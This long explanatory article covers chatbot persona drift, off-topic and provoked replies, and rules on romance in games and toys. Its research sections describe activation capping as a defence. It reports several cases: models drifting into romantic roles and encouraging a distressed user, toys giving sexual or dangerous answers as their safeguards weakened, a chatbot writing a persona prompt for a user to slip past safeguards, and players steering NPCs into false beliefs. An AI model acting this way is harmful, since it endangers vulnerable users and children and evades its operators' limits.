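| 200 in 20 separate conversations of 10 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The risk of an unexpected reply may be the same at every turn, or it may rise as the conversation goes on, which is called drift. A tester who only has ten-reply conversations could hardly tell the two cases apart, even with thousands of conversations. Whether a turn limit helps also depends on which case is true. If the risk is constant, restarting the conversation achieves nothing unless users end up talking less overall. If there is drift, restarting removes most of the risk. Microsoft therefore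 set its limit on the assumption that the cause was drift, or at least something that a fresh start would clear.

### Measuring drift inside a model

It's hard to measure drift by reading transcripts, because the reader has to judge how far out of character each reply is. Developers train chatbots to play a default character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to measure how close it is to that character at any moment. The paper studies three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

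1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether the answers really expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector $r_k$ for each role.
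4. They also had the model answer the questions as its ordinary self and averaged those activations to get a vector $\bar h$ for the default assistant.
5. They subtracted the average of the vectors for fully played roles from the assistant's vector.

$$v = \bar h - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

The result, $v$, is the Assistant Axis. It is computed by the same kind of subtraction as a persona vector, except that one side is an average over many characters. A reply is assistant-like when its activations have a high value along $v$, and a low value means that the model is playing another character.

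The researchers checked that the axis affects behaviour by pushing the models along it. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. There is also a hint of a link to romance, since "romantic" was among the five traits, out of 240, least similar to Gemma's default assistant, though this was not the case for the other two models.

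To study drift, the researchers had three stronger models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models tested stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. The messages that preceded the lowest values included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Roose's question about a shadow self seems to fit that last category, although nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can run this measurement on the 2023 Bing model.

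Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. If they are right, a model might return to normal as soon as the user asks for something practical. This happened in one conversation, where Qwen started out playing a broker of illegal financial information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

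This doesn't rule out an effect of the model's own words. The analysis used only the users' messages as predictors, so it couldn't separately measure the effect of the model's earlier replies. Those replies also influence what the user writes next. A player who gets "I was hoping it was you" will probably answer differently from one who gets "Lamps are on the left". The user and the model may therefore produce drift together, with each message a little warmer than the last. Bing's persistence after Roose changed the subject is also hard to explain if only the latest message matters.

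A model can leave the assistant's range without behaving badly. In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Across the models, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39–0.52), and replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

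The case most like Bing's is a conversation between Llama and a simulated user who was in emotional distress and growing attached to it. At first Llama was reserved and said its purpose was to assist. Later it wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says in its summary, *assistant axis*, that Llama gradually took on the role of the user's romantic companion as it moved down the axis. By the end, the user was talking about leaving the world behind, and Llama encouraged this instead of recognising an emergency. The researchers chose this single conversation as an illustration, so it shows that a model can drift into romance without being told to, but not how often this happens.

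### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, which they call activation capping. While the model is writing, software checks how far the activations $h$ point along $v$. If the value is below a threshold $\tau$, the software adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to the threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

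For example, if $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 4, a reply whose activations have a value of 6 gives a minimum of 0, and nothing changes. If the value is 1, the minimum is −3, so the software adds $3v$, which raises the value to 4. The researchers set the threshold at about the level of a typical assistant reply. They had to make this adjustment in several layers, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

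Capping was tested on 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary) without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a large improvement for a small intervention, but at those starting rates about a quarter to a third of the attempts would still succeed.

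These figures are for prompts that assign a persona, not for long conversations that go wrong gradually. The evidence on drift comes from a handful of case studies, in which the researchers replayed the user's messages from a conversation to a model with capping switched on. In the Llama conversation, the capped model still engaged with the user but suggested contact with other people, and it treated the later messages as signs of serious distress. However, the simulated user had written those messages in response to the uncapped, more romantic Llama. A real user who got less romantic replies from the start might have calmed down, pushed harder or left.

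It isn't known how far these findings apply to the closed models behind many consumer products. None of the three models studied was among the most capable even when the study came out, and none used a separate reasoning stage before answering. Only a company that owns a closed model could easily repeat the measurements on it.

Games and companion apps have a further problem, because their intended persona isn't an assistant. The shopkeeper is supposed to be some distance from the assistant end, so a low value might mean that she has started to flirt, or only that she is telling a good story about a shipwreck. Capping her at the level of a typical assistant might make her safer but would probably also make her sound like customer support. A studio with an open model could try building a separate axis from approved shopkeeper lines and capping along that, but Lu and colleagues didn't test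 this. In earlier work that they cite, Li and colleagues found that models kept to personas set by a system prompt significantly less well within a few turns. They attribute this to "attention decay", meaning that the system prompt gets less weight in the model's calculations as the conversation grows. If this applies to the shopkeeper, her rules against romance weaken along with her manner of speaking.

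### Chat logs from 19 users

Simulated users are convenient, but they don't form romantic attachments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines real conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. Many came to the study through a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

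The team wrote 28 codes, which are labels for things a message might do, such as "the chatbot expresses romantic interest" or "the user expresses isolation". There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. The researchers then labelled a sample of 560 items by hand and compared their labels with the model's results.

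The model agreed with the majority of the human labellers in 77.9% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 49% in this case. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the model and the humans was 0.566, not much below the 0.613 among the humans on a related measure. So the labels are good enough for broad patterns but not for judging a single message. Agreement also varied widely by code, with a kappa of only 0.08 for the code on chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

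Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, allowing for how far along the conversation already was. This held whether the user or the chatbot sent the message. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These results are consistent with the user and the model encouraging each other.

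Romance may keep people talking, but the same pattern could appear if romance had no effect on conversation length. A lonely person with a free evening may be more likely than somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet both to write "I think I love you" and to go on for 300 messages. Users may also save romantic remarks for conversations they already plan to continue. The finding isn't direct evidence of drift either, because the researchers measured how much conversation followed romantic messages, not whether such messages became more frequent as a conversation went on.

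The choice of participants further limits the conclusions. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who had long or romantic conversations and were fine afterwards. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of users have such experiences, or to determine whether romantic messages are more common among people who come to harm. The paper also gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. The study is mainly useful as a record of what happened in severe cases. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so some conversations were much longer than the 15 turns that Lu and colleagues simulated.

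### Tests of talking toys

Some evidence comes from toys on sale. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, included four toys with chatbots in its 2025 report on toy safety. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and the small Robot MINI, for children between 3 and 12. Kumma did worst. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) says that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in depth. According to an excerpt from the PIRG report on FlowingData (2025), one toy introduced sexual ideas that the testers hadn't brought up, so persistent questioning can't account for everything it said.

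A day after the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By December the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks.

Conversation length was central to PIRG's findings when it tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, began by treating the tester as a child but later lost that context and had sexually explicit conversations. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. In a statement carried by ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report,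 described guardrails that "deteriorate the longer you talk to them". At two or three exchanges a minute, 20 minutes is 40 to 60 replies. A tester who tried each toy for five minutes might have passed both.

Drift probably explains part of this. If the risk of a bad reply were constant, bad replies would be scattered through the session and the toy would go back to normal after each one, whereas Cross describes safeguards that stayed weak. But she also says that it took extended questioning to get past them. The testers' questions presumably became more pointed as the session went on, which would produce worse answers late in the conversation even without drift. PIRG could separate the effect of drift from that of more pointed questions by asking a toy with a blank history the question that succeeded at minute 30.

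Chatbots can fail without a long conversation. WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* describes an Atlanta television station's test in which the Alilo bunny refused to say where the matches were. On another occasion it answered a similar question and suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove. Random sampling or a small difference in wording could explain the change. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that a separate test by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found 27% of replies from three toys inappropriate for children. If that risk stayed constant, ten replies would include at least one inappropriate one 96% of the time. Ordinary children would presumably get fewer inappropriate replies, because professional testers try to elicit them.

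ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that PIRG's 2026 retest found improvements in both Kumma and Miko 3, and that parents can now switch off Miko 3's chatbot. However, a representative of PIRG's Maryland branch said that all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous household items such as knives or bleach, according to Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* adds that Amazon now requires approval to sell such toys on its site, and that New York and California have passed temporary bans on chatbot toys.

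### When memory carries drift into the next session

A turn limit or a restart counters drift because the model no longer has the earlier conversation to continue, but stored memory can undo this. The GoLabs panda could resume a conversation a month later, and Cross told KERO that switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards once they had deteriorated. She pointed out that the toy could carry context from a conversation with an adult or an older sibling into play with a younger child.

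Drift can build up across sessions even if a product doesn't save whole transcripts. Suppose the game ends every chat with the shopkeeper after ten replies but saves a short summary, such as "She told him she'd miss him when he sails." The next session starts with that sentence in the model's context, and a reply that would have been out of character on the first day is now consistent with what she has already said. In the invented example above, 20 separate conversations carried a risk of 2.2%. If memory preserved all of the drift, they would carry the same 23% risk as one conversation of 200 replies. A real summary probably preserves only some of it. A note about the player's relationship with the shopkeeper is likely to have more effect than a harmless note that the player bought a lamp. *Fortnite* characters can't accumulate drift in this way, because their sessions clear after each round.

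Users can also carry a persona from one conversation to the next themselves. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues, who repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play, asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described it as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, refining it along the way.

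## Why chatbots leave their subject or say what players provoke

In January 2024, a customer of the British parcel firm DPD couldn't get its chatbot to find his missing parcel, so he asked it for a poem criticising the company, and it wrote one. He then asked it to swear, and it replied with an obscenity and a promise to be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing", as Fortune (2024) reported. The customer got these off-topic replies by asking for them directly, without a long conversation.

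The parcel firm DPD switched off the AI part of its chat service and blamed an error after a system update the day before. It said it had used AI there successfully for years, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. DPD didn't identify the error, but the update may have dropped an instruction or connected the service to a different model. In both cases, the ability to write rude poems presumably came with the model, since DPD had no reason to add it.

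### A narrow job for a general model

A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parcels usually describes that job in the system prompt of a general model, rather than training a model that knows only about parcels. The model can still write verse or explain chemistry, and may do so if a user asks directly.

Developers reward general assistants for being useful on almost any subject, so training favours answering. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, rejects help given in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". This is sensible for an assistant that people consult about everything, but a parcel chatbot should decline questions unrelated to parcels, which its model has probably had far more practice answering than declining. Anthropic adds that being helpful is not the same as pleasing the user, and that the model has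 to take account of the businesses that build on it.

The sampling formula, reduced to a choice between answering and declining, shows how a change of wording can tip the result:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-r)}}$$

Here $h$ is how strongly training and the user's request favor answering, and $r$ is how much the developer's rule reduces that. With invented values of $h = 6$ and $r = 8$, the model answers an off-topic question 12% of the time. The rule may have less effect if the user words the question so that it looks like part of the job. If $r$ drops to 5, the model answers 73% of the time.

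Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to an assigned job. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden subjects, gave examples of refusals and supplied a fallback reply. The researchers then asked 3,351 factual exam questions on unrelated subjects. They asked them plainly at first, then in a disguised form that another model had written to resemble the assistant's normal work. They also asked 50 legitimate questions per assistant, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The overall score combines the two:

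$$S=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

$A$ is the percentage of legitimate questions that the model accepts, and $R$ is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
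| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

A model can keep to its subject, and two flagship models from 2025 mostly did. Lighter models from the same companies did much worse, which matters for games because a studio that needs fast, cheap replies will be tempted to use one. Mistral refused off-topic questions at high rates, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Few real customers disguise an anatomy question as a banking enquiry, so the disguised column greatly overstates how often a company would see this failure. The column is better evidence of how much a model's compliance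 with its instructions depends on wording.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 30B refused 99.5% of the plain questions, up from 82%, but the 32B version fell from 97% to 38%. A reminder to go back to the system prompt, added after the user's question, raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%. Llama could evidently recognise most of these questions as off-topic, but without the reminder the system prompt had too little influence on its replies.

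One lapse also makes further lapses more likely. Lei and colleagues began with a disguised off-topic question that a model had already answered as a personnel assistant, then asked it other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. All five models tested got worse at refusing disguised questions, although Gemma and Mistral still refused nearly all the plain ones. The off-topic answer had become part of the text the model was continuing, as "darling" does once the shopkeeper has said it.

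Users can push a chatbot out of its role without meaning to. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) simulated people with ordinary motives, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour, in 3,600 conversations with three models playing five roles. Failures clustered where the role required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. One role was a game villain who had to stay menacing but respect a player's signals to ease off. The two open models overrode those signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character, so the same villain would need different corrections on different models. GPT-5-mini ran both the simulations and the grading, so the results depend heavily on one model's judgment.

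### When the instruction itself is off-topic

On May 14, 2025, users of X noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok turned to South Africa when one person asked about a picture of a dog and when another asked about a baseball player's performance. When users complained that this was off-topic, Grok apologised and then went back to talking about South Africa.

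xAI's explanation was that somebody had changed the system prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. According to the statement, which IT-Online carried, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI didn't name the person responsible, who had got around its existing review of prompt changes.

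Grok followed this instruction even when the question was about a dog, while other models ignored instructions to stay on their subject. A likely reason is that a rule against answering conflicts directly with the user's request, but an instruction to bring something up conflicts with it much less. The system prompt is also part of every conversation, so one bad line can affect many replies. If a line added to the shopkeeper's prompt spoiled 1% of her replies, that would be 40,000 a day, compared with 40 if one reply in 100,000 went wrong by chance.

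A broad instruction can also affect subjects that its author never considered. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt may have instructed it to distrust mainstream accounts in general. But the text of that prompt came from Grok, and a model asked for its instructions can invent text that was never in them.

xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three changes, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The review requirement addresses the cause that xAI gave most directly. Publication lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, provided that the published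 prompt is the one in use.

Factors other than the prompt also affect what Grok says. In February 2025, xAI withdrew an instruction that protected Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, and blamed the instruction on a former OpenAI employee. The Decoder reports that Grok still wasn't repeating its old criticism in April, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Further training could explain this, but it wouldn't be visible in the prompt.

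Some off-topic replies come from scripts that are older than the chatbot's language model, so a better model would not prevent them. In early 2026, Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, told customers about its "mother". According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), these lines were apparently scripts that people had written years before. The software probably inserted one whenever a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth. Woolworths deleted the scripts.

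### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On May 16, 2025, Epic added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in a recreation of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's agreement. According to a leaker quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), the character's rules barred him from using sexual or romantic language and from saying or repeating offensive words.

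PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern and that by 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which Vader repeated a streamer's swear words while scolding her for vulgarity. His disapproval was in character, but the line broke the reported rule. About 40 minutes later, a clip appeared in which he seemed to say a homophobic slur. GamesRadar+ couldn't tell how the players had obtained it or whether they had edited the recording. The streamer in the first clip also got him to talk about romantic partners.

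Epic said it had corrected the problem "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game" and that it shouldn't happen again. It announced the correction at 11:19, when the first clip had been circulating for nearly three hours. Epic may have made the change well before announcing it, or it may have counted the 30 minutes from a later incident. Half an hour is too short to retrain a model, so the company presumably changed a filter or the instructions. Such a change can block wording Epic already knows about, but players will try other wording.

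### False beliefs and sexual role-play in *Where Winds Meet*

Players of *Where Winds Meet* manipulated what its NPCs treated as true as well as what they said. PC Gamer reported that one player convinced a guard called Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child, then demanded child support and later told him the child had died. According to GamingBolt, the child was supposedly 25 by then, but Zhao accepted this too, and the chat text described him falling to the ground crying.

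Unless the software supplies a record of events in the game, a player's claim is just another part of the story for the model to continue. A record doesn't fully solve this problem. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), which tested models as narrators of interactive stories, describes cases where players pressured models into contradicting facts the system was explicitly tracking.

Players can also prompt romance by giving a character false information. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) shows part of a sexual role-play with an NPC, from a screenshot that moderators had removed from the game's Reddit forum. The player seems to have first lied to the character about her husband. The model then continued the scene in character, though Kotaku thought the result fairly mild. Making a character married may not keep her from flirting, because the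 player may be able to rewrite that fact.

Much of the other off-topic play was harmless. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* describes one player who rapped at length with a drunk and another who tried to turn a cook vegan and devised an advertising strategy for a woodcutter.

Published sources do not seem to confirm claims that the developer, Everstone Studio, later narrowed these conversations. Gamepressure says the developers had "put some limits in place", but it was describing an attempt to pull an NPC out of its historical period. Around February 2026, PCGamesN's *NetEase denies claims made by Suda51* still listed unscripted AI conversations among the game's features. Everstone could still have tightened its limits on sexual content without announcing it. The clearest change on record expanded the conversations. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI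 Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* reports that its reviewer could get only set lines from the NPCs before the global release, but found them fully working afterwards.

### Who is responsible for a provoked reply?

Wccftech's reviewer treats pushing the NPCs as part of the fun, and there is a reasonable case for letting players do it. Someone who spends an evening persuading a fictional character into a love scene knows what they're asking for. If the exchange is private text, nobody else sees it unless the player publishes it. Tighter limits might also stop harmless conversations like those with the cook and the woodcutter. On this view, a player who works to get an offensive line and then posts it has little reason to complain.

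That argument is much weaker when other people can hear the reply. Vader answered nearby players aloud, and Jones's family had said that he wanted "fans of all ages" to enjoy the character. A child near a stranger who is baiting Vader hasn't provoked anything. Epic offered parental controls and a way to report Vader, but the controls only help if a parent has already set them, and a child can't report a slur until after hearing it.

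Clips spread a reply far beyond the people who were present. The DPD customer's post had drawn more than 25,000 likes when TechInformed (2024) wrote about it, and DPD had to explain itself. A studio with a popular game should also expect many players to try to provoke its chatbots. *Where Winds Meet* has had over 100 million players, according to its publisher, NetEase Games, in *Where Winds Meet 1st Anniversary Launches Today* (2026). If only one in 10,000 tried to get an NPC to say something obscene, that would be 10,000 people.

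The law gives only partial guidance. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement refund after buying his ticket, although no such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected this. In the University of Sydney article, Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, concludes that a business is responsible for what its system says. But the passenger had asked an honest question and relied on the answer, so it is unclear how a tribunal would treat someone who had set out to obtain a slur.

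Adults playing a game meant for adults are probably responsible for most of what they provoke a character to say in private. If a game admits children, the studio has to plan for players provoking a voiced character, whoever is to blame. Punishing the first streamer wouldn't have stopped the next one from trying the same words. Epic changed Vader instead, and later wrote rules for outside creators who build talking characters.

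## What companies and laws allow a chatbot to say about romance

Suppose a chatbot playing a harbour-town shopkeeper greets a regular customer with "I was hoping it was you." The character's writer finds the line charming, but a tester reports it as a romantic advance. If the studio hasn't written down what the character may say, it can't settle the disagreement. It also can't measure how often the chatbot fails, because two people counting failures in the same thousand replies would get different totals.

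OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A model also rarely knows much about the user's situation, so specific rules make its replies to similar messages more consistent. OpenAI adds that its staff could often agree on a tradeoff once they had to write it down precisely.

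The Spec illustrates many of its rules with a short request, a reply that follows the rule and a reply that breaks it, usually for a borderline case. Without such examples, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. In its February 2025 wording, the Spec ruled out erotica except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user wondered whether ChatGPT could now write explicit messages, while another thought the sentence clearly ruled them out. The word "creative" probably caused the disagreement, since role-play is arguably creative writing.

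Meta's internal Content Risk Standards contained statements permitting romantic interactions with children until Meta removed those statements in 2025 after criticism, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Deleting them didn't change what the models had learned, so Meta also announced that it would train the models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors. It said it would also keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play. Meta called these steps temporary and promised further controls. "Sexual flirtation" is narrower than romance, so it might not include a chatbot telling a 13-year-old that it misses her.

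### How permissions stack

The company that trained the model behind the game's shopkeeper, the platform that carries the game (if there is one), and the law all limit what she may say. The studio chooses what to allow within those limits, and the player can ask for anything the studio allows. A romantic reply is acceptable only if all of them permit it.

OpenAI builds its models to follow what it calls the chain of command. Each rule in its Model Spec and each instruction from a developer or user has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Developers and users can't override the hard rules, but other rules are defaults that apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but it should generally make fun of a user who asks it to. Similarly, a user's request for flirtation could override a default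 of polite reserve, but it shouldn't override a ban in the developer's system prompt. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should also take account of the businesses that build on them.

Players can also try to sneak permission into text that the developer supplies on their behalf. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) gives an example in which a shop's developer pastes in a customer's saved preferences and tells the model to use them for style but not for substance. The preferences ask for a thank-you phrase at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The correct reply uses the phrase and refuses the discount. The distinction is harder to apply to the shopkeeper. A saved preference such as "call me darling" seems to concern only style, but following it would break the studio's rule.

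Platform rules and laws bind the studio, which has to turn them into prompts, filters and settings for the model. Even OpenAI's own rules, set out in its Model Spec, are not a reliable guide to what its models will do. The company usually aims the Spec zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, and it admits that training can teach a model something inconsistent with the Spec or generalise in unintended ways, so a studio that uses one of these models still has to test it.

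### OpenAI's rules for adults and teenagers

Sexual content involving minors, real or fictional, is the only content that OpenAI's October 2025 Spec prohibits in all circumstances. If a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, the model should refuse and may offer a version without sexual detail. It may still discuss the subject factually for sex education. Erotica for adults is classed as sensitive content, a less restricted category that the model may produce only in certain contexts.

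None of these rules determine whether the shopkeeper may say "I was hoping it was you" to an adult, because the line isn't sexual. That decision seems to be up to the developer.

OpenAI's rules are much stricter for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists romantic or sexualised role-play, self-harm and dangerous activities among the areas where the model should take extra care with teenagers. OpenAI also applies the teenage rules when it isn't confident of a user's age. According to Fox News, the rules require models to avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even if nothing graphic occurs. They seem aimed at models acting as a teenager's lover rather than at romance as a subject, so a 15-year-old could presumably still get help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

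In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the company will bar it from using romantic language or terms of endearment. This rule is stricter than most people would set for a human shopkeeper, since it excludes "my dear" as well as "my darling". A reviewer can apply it without guessing what the speaker meant, but it doesn't cover sentences like "I was hoping it was you", which contains no pet name or openly romantic word.

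These rules apply to ChatGPT, and a studio that builds on OpenAI's models has to decide how many of them to adopt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes some ready-made teen safety policies that OpenAI has published for developers, including one on romantic or violent role-play. The company offers them as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety, and they don't include all of its internal safeguards.

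### The shelved adult mode and the argument over it

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would be able to produce erotica for verified adults. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, later said this "adult mode" would launch in early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026.

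Altman had defended the idea as one example of "allowing more user freedom for adults". He said that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and that it would still put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers (Fortune, 2025). In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives a similar reason for not wanting its models to choose which instructions to obey based on what it thinks is good for society, which is that it would then be deciding what is moral for everyone.

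Game makers can also argue that romance was accepted in games long before language models. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, give the example of *The Witcher 3*, a 2015 role-playing game that lets players pursue romances with scripted characters and won more than 250 awards. If adults may court a character whose lines a writer wrote, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't court one whose lines a model generates. The comparison is fair, though all three authors work at Reed Smith, a law firm with a video-game practice, and so tend to see the matter as publishers do.

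People who want to exclude romance worry mostly about what an ongoing relationship with a product does to its user. Unlike a scripted romance, which ends when the script does, a generated one can continue as long as the user keeps typing, and the company may earn more the longer it lasts. The company can also end the relationship without asking the user. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested that they had lost AI friends and romantic partners. Another objection concerns consent. A model that goes along with almost every legal sexual scenario leaves all the choice to the user, but one that simulates consent could mislead people about what language models are and how they work.

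Altman's argument seems strong for a single erotic story written at an adult's request. It is weaker for a relationship, where the company supplies the partner, sets the price and can change the partner's character overnight. The GPT-4o protests fit both positions, since they show that some users valued these relationships and that a product decision could end them. Neither side has a good estimate of how many adults come to harm, which is the evidence that would help most.

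The shopkeeper's game admits 13-year-olds, so this argument hardly matters unless the studio can tell which players are adults.

### Epic restricts the role, Roblox the format

Epic Games added a romance rule for *Fortnite*'s outside creators on April 16, 2026. *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (Epic Games, 2026) gives the full text of Rule 1.22.2, which forbids creators to design a character who acts as the player's date, lover or any other "intimate companion". Neighbouring rules forbid personas designed to give medical or mental health guidance, and attempts to bypass Epic's safety systems. Penalties go up to an account ban. The change log in *Fortnite Developer Rules* (Epic Games, 2026) summarizes the rule as a ban on personas that role-play as a romantic partner, so a creator who reads only the log could wrongly conclude that a character may act as the player's date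 for one evening.

The rule applies to what the creator designs, so Epic can check it by reading the persona before any player uses the character. A creator who describes a character as "a lonely widow who falls for every traveller" has probably broken it, but one whose plain shopkeeper flirts once through random sampling probably hasn't broken this particular rule. Epic relies on safety layers around the model to catch that kind of reply. A married innkeeper who talks fondly about her husband should be fine, since she isn't the player's partner, but it's less clear whether the rule allows an innkeeper to invite the player to a harvest dance.

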